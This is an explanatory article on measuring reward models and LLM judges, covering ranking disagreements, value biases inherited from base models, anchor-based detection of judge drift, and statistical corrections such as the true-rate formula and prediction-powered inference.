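Benchmarks such as RewardBench usually report pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. Like the win rate, pair accuracy depends only on which answer in each pair scores higher. A reward model can therefore be equally accurate on medical and legal questions however much its average scores on the two differ.

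As with the MiniMax releases, reward models can be equally accurate and still give different verdicts. Two models that are each right on 71 percent of pairs could agree on anywhere from 42 to 100 percent of them. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 59 percent. The largest T5 models with different pretraining preferred the same summary in 78 percent of pairs of new summaries, so they seem to share many errors but far from all. This comparison is rough because the accuracy and agreement figures come from different sets of summaries.

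### Different base models

Developers often build reward models on base models from different companies, and these base models differ in much more than a random seed. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared how reward models based on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma rank individual words. Those based on Llama favored words about agency, such as achievement and independence, while those based on Gemma favored words about communion, meaning warmth and connection to other people. The paper found the same pattern in an earlier study's scores for every token in the models' vocabularies.

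The paper traced this difference to the base models. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models already assigned different probabilities to the two kinds of words, and so did the versions trained to follow instructions. The paper also used the difference between the two models' probabilities as a reward, and this reward favored the same words as the actual reward models.

If the bias carries over to full answers, a Llama-based reward model would rank a chatbot that encourages independence above one that stresses relationships, and a Gemma-based one would do the reverse. They would disagree even if both chatbots answered the same prompts, which would cancel the offset. However, single-word scores are only indirect evidence about how these models score full answers.

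### Reworded inputs

Rewording can change how even a single reward model ranks answers. *reWordBench* (2025), from Meta, altered the inputs of reward models in ways that should not change either the meaning or which answer is better. Leading reward models became substantially less accurate even after small changes, in some cases scoring well below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

A shift in the zero point can't explain such a drop, because adding the same amount to both answers' scores doesn't change pair accuracy. Noise alone could lower accuracy only to chance, so with accuracy below 50 percent, the change must have consistently favored the worse answer. The paper suggests that reward models may owe part of their high benchmark scores to overfitting, having learned features peculiar to the benchmark's kind of text. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which repeated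 the test on reward models based on Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, also describes reward models as relying on superficial formatting.

*reWordBench* also found that training reward models to give paraphrases similar scores made them more robust to other kinds of changes too. A chatbot improved with one of these reward models gave better answers, winning up to 59 percent of comparisons against a chatbot improved with a conventionally trained one.

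## Keeping scores comparable when the judge changes

A team can adjust the scores of two reward models because it knows that they use different scales, but a team monitoring a live product may not know when its judge's scale has changed. Suppose a judge model scores a customer-service chatbot's answers from 0 to 1, and the average falls from 0.80 in March to 0.74 in April. Either the chatbot got worse or the provider updated the judge. Undoing the chatbot's latest update would make sense only if the chatbot got worse.

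### Anchors in a stream of new answers

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses a fixed set of 200 texts, called anchors, to tell whether the judge or the chatbot has changed. People score the anchors before monitoring starts. After every fifth new answer, the monitoring program picks an anchor at random and sends it to the current judge. The chatbot can't affect the anchors, because they already exist. If the judge's average score for them moves by more than its usual noise, the judge, its prompt or its software must have changed.

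In an invented example, people gave the anchors an average score of 0.70 and the judge originally gave them 0.75. The table shows three results the team might find in April, when the chatbot's average has dropped by 0.06.

| Judge's average on the anchors | Change in the judge | Change left for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | None | −0.06 |
| 0.69 | −0.06 | None |
| 0.72 | −0.03 | −0.03 |

The last column assumes that the judge's severity changed by the same amount on the anchors as on the chatbot's answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much stricter than its predecessor on Portuguese essays but slightly more lenient on English ones, so the anchors need to resemble the texts the team monitors.

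The team can detect a change in the judge without human scores. Because the human scores stay fixed, any change in the average gap between judge and human equals the change in the judge's average. Human scores mainly reduce noise, because when they correlate well with the judge's scores, the gap varies less from text to text than the judge's score does. The team also needs them to tell whether the new version's scores are closer to people's than the old version's, and to correct the judge's scores afterwards.

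### A test that stays valid at every look

When nothing has changed, a significance test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm if the team runs it once. Running it again after every new score gives it many more chances to raise one. Li simulated this practice on streams of scores in which nothing changed, and the test raised a false alarm in 75 percent of them on one dataset and 67 percent on another.

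An anytime-valid test keeps its false-alarm rate however often the team looks at it. Li's version works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each anchor score multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ × (baseline − g), where g = (judge score − human score + 1) / 2

The formula for g converts the gap to a number between 0 and 1. The baseline is the original judge's average g on the anchors, and λ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier scores. If the judge hasn't changed, g equals the baseline on average, so the wealth does not tend to grow. If the judge has become stricter, g is usually lower than the baseline and the wealth grows. A second series of bets with the sign reversed detects a more lenient judge.

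The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality (1939). If a bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and the bets are fair, the probability of reaching 100 is at most 1 in 100, no matter how long the betting continues. Five scoring criteria with two directions each make ten series of bets, so if an alarm is raised when any series reaches 100, the probability of a false alarm is at most 10 percent.

If the judge becomes stricter by 0.15, g falls by 0.075, and with λ = 2 the wealth grows by a factor of 1.15 per anchor score. If all anchors had the same gap, the wealth would pass 100 after 33 scores, or 165 new answers. If the judge became stricter by only 0.05, passing 100 would take 95 scores, or 475 answers. Real gaps vary, which slows detection.

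A similar test checks whether the chatbot's quality is falling. A stricter judge also lowers the chatbot's scores, so this test's alarm can go off first even when the chatbot is fine. Li therefore adds a waiting period of, say, 300 answers after the chatbot alarm. If the anchor alarm goes off before the chatbot alarm or during this period, Li concludes that the judge changed.

### What the anchors detected

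Li tested the method on chatbot answers from the HelpSteer2 dataset and summaries from the TL;DR dataset, both with human ratings. Each simulated stream had 1,200 texts, and the change came after the 300th. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the original judge. The table shows how many streams out of 60 led to the verdict that the judge had changed.

| What changed | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 |
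| Only the quality of the texts | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced the judge | 60 | 50 |
| The judge got a stricter prompt | 57 | 60 |
| Stricter prompt and lower quality | 53 | 60 |

Switching to Gemini 3.5 Flash raised average scores by at most 0.07 on any criterion, so detecting it in most streams is a good result. Another table gives the HelpSteer2 detection rate as 97 percent instead of 60 out of 60, probably because it leaves out alarms that went off before the change. Detection took a median of 498 texts after the change, or about 100 anchor scores. The Page–Hinkley test, an older method that Li tuned to give few false alarms, detected this change in only 8 percent of the HelpSteer2 streams.

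With a smaller set of 50 anchors and one anchor score per 20 texts, the method detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 4 of 60 streams on each dataset. Li also simulated a judge that was stricter by 0.25, using the same sparse anchors and a waiting period of 50 texts. The alarm for falling quality then went off so much earlier that the method wrongly attributed the lower scores to the system in 48 HelpSteer2 streams and 58 TL;DR streams.

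The last row of the table counts a verdict against the judge as correct even though quality had also fallen, so a team that gets this verdict still has to check its chatbot after correcting for the new judge. The test for falling quality was less reliable than the anchor test. When only quality fell, the method correctly identified the system as the cause in 41 HelpSteer2 streams and 56 TL;DR streams. The whole setup cost about 64 percent as much as having Gemini 3.1 Pro score every text.

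The anchor test measures only the average gap on each criterion, so it can miss a change in ranking such as the one from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, which barely moved the average score. To detect this, a team also has to compare rankings, as in Zhang and Yang's three-question audit. The anchor test can also miss a judge becoming stricter only about computer code, since that would have little effect on the average of a mixed anchor set.

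Li treats the baseline as exact because the original judge's anchor scores are on file. But it is exact only if the same judge would give the same average again. If the judge is noisy, the stored average is slightly off, and a test that keeps accumulating evidence could eventually raise a false alarm because of that error. Scoring each anchor several times before monitoring starts makes this less likely.

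### Recovering a true rate

Once a team knows that its judge has changed, it needs a way to put the old and new results on the same scale. For judges that only pass or fail an answer, it can solve the flag-rate formula used for safety classifiers for the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which dates from a 1978 paper in epidemiology:

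true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The true rate is the share of answers that are good. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. The team measures sensitivity and specificity on answers that people have labeled.

Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are good. The old judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so it passes 60 percent of all answers. The new judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, so it passes 45 percent. The pass rate falls even though the chatbot hasn't changed. The formula gives 50 percent for both judges, from 0.3 / 0.6 for the old one and 0.35 / 0.7 for the new one.

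The correction carries over to a new dataset only if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity there as on the labeled answers, though the share of good answers may differ. Safety classifiers often failed to meet this condition because their false-alarm rates varied widely between datasets. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into a statistical model and lets them differ between groups of texts. This helps if the team can identify the groups in which the judge behaves differently.

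The number of labels needed depends on how often the judge is wrong. If the judge has scored a very large number of unlabeled answers, the standard error of the corrected rate is about

√((1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀) / m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁) / m₁) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where θ is the true rate, q₁ the sensitivity, q₀ the specificity, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of labeled good and bad answers. With 100 of each, the old judge's estimate of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

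Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce a 95 percent confidence interval less than 10 points wide, but the example is unusually favorable. The judge passes 30 percent of the answers, the same share it would pass if all of them were bad. The estimated true rate is therefore 0, and the interval can't extend below that. At a true rate of 50 percent, the same judge would need about 640 labels for an interval 10 points wide.

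Changes over time need fewer labels than levels do, as long as one judge scores both months. An error in the measured specificity mostly cancels, because

change in true rate = change in observed rate / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the old judge's pass rate falls from 60 to 54 percent, the true rate has fallen from 50 to 40 percent.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another correction also works for numerical scores. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in *Prediction-powered inference* (2023) as a general way to combine a few reliable measurements with many predictions by a model. For a judge, it is

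estimate = judge's average on all answers + average of (human score − judge score) on the labeled answers

Suppose the old judge's scores for 10,000 answers average 6.8. On 100 of those answers, picked at random, human scores average 6.1 and the judge's average 6.9. The judge scores these 0.8 higher than people do, so we subtract 0.8 from 6.8 and estimate that human scores would average 6.0 across all 10,000 answers. The new judge's scores average 5.9 on the full set and 6.0 on the same 100 answers. It scores those 0.1 lower than people do, so we add 0.1 to 5.9 and again get 6.0. In practice, the two estimates would differ slightly by chance.

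The method corrects only the average score, so it works even if the two judges rank the answers differently. It doesn't identify which of the 10,000 answers the new judge scored wrongly.

With so many unlabeled answers, the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the labeled ones:

standard error ≈ standard deviation of (human score − judge score) / √(number of labels)

If the differences between human and judge scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, 96 human labels give a margin of error of 0.2 points. Using a judge may save few labels compared with using human scores alone. On the Portuguese essays, the human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points and the differences about 160, so 100 human scores combined with a judge would give an estimate about as precise as 127 human scores alone.

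A later version, PPI++, gives the judge a weight λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the labeled answers)

With λ = 1, this is the original formula. If the judge's scores are barely related to the human ones, the best λ is close to 0 and the estimate is close to the human average.

Prediction-powered inference requires the average difference between human and judge scores to be the same on the labeled answers as on the rest. Choosing the labeled answers at random ensures this, apart from chance variation, but labels from another dataset may not meet the requirement. For example, if a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and 75 percent of the labeled answers are good, the judge also passes 75 percent, so the average difference is 0. On a new dataset where 50 percent of answers are good, the judge passes 60 percent, and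 prediction-powered inference does not correct this figure. Lee and colleagues found this bias in simulations, while the true-rate formula remained accurate. However, their simulations kept sensitivity and specificity constant, as the true-rate formula assumes.

### One calibration for two chatbots

Labels are expensive, so a team may want to measure the judge's errors on one chatbot's answers and use them to correct its scores for another chatbot. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using biology questions from MMLU-Pro. The chatbots were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the judges were Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B. The table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals.

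| Method | Mistral Large | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| True-rate correction, shared labels | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| True-rate correction, separate labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

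Applying the same correction to both chatbots made the error larger. When both get the same sensitivity and specificity, the correction only divides the uncorrected difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a quantity known as Youden's J. For Mistral Large on Qwen's answers, J was 0.38, so the difference went from −12.7 to about −33. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign of the difference, so shared labels can't correct a ranking that the judge reversed.

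Mistral Large's verdicts on Gemma 3's answers were close to random (J = 0.09), which is why the true-rate correction with separate labels gave such wide intervals. PPI++ identified the correct winner but overestimated its lead.

Fiedler recommends measuring J for each chatbot and not sharing labels if the values clearly differ. But this check can miss problems. On math questions, the chatbots were almost tied and the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction with Mistral Large still showed Gemma 3 trailing by 8.9 points.

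### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, add a check for whether an existing calibration still applies. They first use isotonic regression to fit a curve that converts judge scores to the labels of a more reliable source. The curve's average output on the labeled answers matches the average label. An optional step adjusts for features such as length, in case the judge overrates long answers.

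Suppose equal numbers of labeled answers have judge scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and their average labels are 0.50, 0.62, 0.58 and 0.75. The middle two averages are in the wrong order, so the curve assigns 0.60 to both. If 20, 30, 30 and 20 percent of a second chatbot's answers get these four scores, its raw average is 0.75 and its calibrated average is 0.61.

The check requires labels for a small sample of the second chatbot's answers. The team tests whether the average of

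label − calibrated score

is zero. If it isn't, the team has to fit a new curve or stop reporting absolute scores for this chatbot. Suppose the average over 50 answers is −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error is 0.028, so the calibration passes. But the 95 percent interval runs from −0.075 to +0.035, and a real bias of −0.05 would be hard to detect with so few labels.

The curve also provides no information about scores that no labeled answer received. In the example, a judge score of 1.0 is above the labeled range, and the usual software would extend the curve as a flat line and return 0.75. If a new judge gave many answers a 1.0, the calibrated average could be much too low. The check on labeled answers would detect this error if the sample included enough answers with a score of 1.0.

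A cheaper warning sign is the overlap between two distributions of judge scores. Landesberg and Narayan measure it with the Bhattacharyya affinity:

sum over all scores of √(share of first group × share of second group)

The affinity is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap. If 40 percent of the new scores are 1.0 and the rest are distributed as before, it is √0.6, or 0.77. The paper requires at least 0.85, but for a different method, which estimates a new chatbot's quality by reweighting an old one's answers. Computing the affinity requires no labels, so a team could also use it to decide when to collect more labels.

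The researchers tested the calibration on five chatbot configurations answering 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. With labels for about 250 of the prompts (5 percent), it put 99 percent of pairs in the right order. The check passed three configurations and failed one the researchers had designed to be unhelpful, whose labels averaged 0.31 below its calibrated scores. However, GPT-5 supplied the labels, so the experiment shows only that a cheap judge can predict the labels of a more expensive one. Human labels might be harder to predict because they are noisier. GPT-5 may also be replaced, which would change the scale the cheap judge is calibrated to.

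### How many labels a judge can save

Since every correction needs human labels, a team could also just average those labels and do without a judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how much a judge adds. For pass/fail verdicts, they proved that a random sample of labeled answers combined with a judge is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many labels without one, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. This limit applies to every unbiased method that uses only the verdicts and labels, however many answers the judge scores.

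They also proved that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the system it evaluates, so such a judge can at most double the value of the labels. This is because a good system rarely fails, so many of the failures a weaker judge reports are the judge's own mistakes.

Suppose 90 percent of a system's answers are good and two judges each give the right verdict 85 percent of the time. The first judge marks every bad answer as bad, so all its mistakes are on good answers. Its ρ² is 0.33, and 100 labels used with it are as informative as 150 without it. The second judge marks only 40 percent of the bad answers as bad. Its ρ² is 0.07, and 100 labels used with it are as informative as 108 without it. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how many labels a judge will save.

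Uncorrected verdicts by a weaker judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge would answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. System A answers the same 80 and 5 others correctly, and system B answers the same 80 and 10 others correctly, so their true scores are 85 and 90. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks correct answers as wrong and wrong answers as right, so it gives A 95 (80 + 15) and B 90 (80 + 10).

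In experiments with GPT-4 and other judges of its time, the factor was mostly below two, and often well below. The exceptions were strong models judging much weaker ones, such as Llama 2 7B. Newer judges are better, but so are the systems they evaluate, and the proof depends only on whether the judge or the system it evaluates is more accurate.

Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that the limit doesn't hold when judging is easier than answering. For example, checking a proof may be easier than finding one. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from two to four. Labeling different kinds of answers separately might also help, but in their experiments it rarely gained more than a factor of two.

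Lee and colleagues found that their correction beats human labels alone only if the judge is accurate enough. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85, even in the best case of a true rate of 50 percent. If both are 0.90, the correction is better for true rates between about 17 and 83 percent. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. GPT-4.1 Mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

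A stronger reply is that the limit applies to a single measurement, and a team can reuse its labels. A company that measures its chatbot every month needs new human labels each time if it has no judge, but with a judge and the true-rate correction it could use one labeled set all year. This saves labeling only while the judge's error rates stay constant, and the company can't know whether they have without labeling some new answers.

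Landesberg and Narayan report that their method costs one-fourteenth as much as labeling everything. This is compatible with the limit because Dorner and colleagues compare methods of equal precision, and labeling all 4,961 answers from each system would give a much more precise result than the calibration does. The figure also seems to leave out most of the cost of checking. If a judge score costs 1 unit and a label costs 16, labeling every answer from five systems costs 80 units per prompt. Five judge scores plus labels for 5 percent of one system's answers cost 5.8 units, about one-fourteenth as much. Labeling 5 percent of every system's answers would raise the cost to 9 units, about one-ninth of the cost of full labeling.

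Using no trusted labels is risky even for rankings. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that paired comparisons alone can't separate an answer's quality from a judge's bias toward a certain presentation. If longer answers keep winning, they may be better or the judge may favor length. A few trusted labels are enough to test for such a bias. Of the 15 judges in the paper, the cheap ones strongly favored long answers and the most capable ones didn't. Moving to a better judge could therefore lower a wordy chatbot's rank even if its answers stay the same.

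### Rerunning the labeled set

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which helped make judge models popular, warned that scores for single answers would probably fluctuate more than verdicts on pairs of answers if the judge changed.

According to Fiedler, LangChain, which makes software for building AI applications, and a Microsoft blog both recommend rerunning the evaluation on the same human-labeled answers whenever the judge changes. This is enough to update all three corrections, because the human labels remain valid and only the judge's scores need replacing. For 200 labeled answers, that takes 200 calls to the new judge, or a few times more if the team averages over runs and prompt wordings.

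If the chatbot has changed too, the new judge's error rates on last year's answers may not apply to this year's, as Fiedler's biology results and the experiments with fine-tuned judges suggest. A team that replaces both at once should therefore have people label some of the new chatbot's answers, in addition to rescoring the old ones. If the old judge is still available, scoring the new answers with both versions also shows how much of the change in the average came from the judge.
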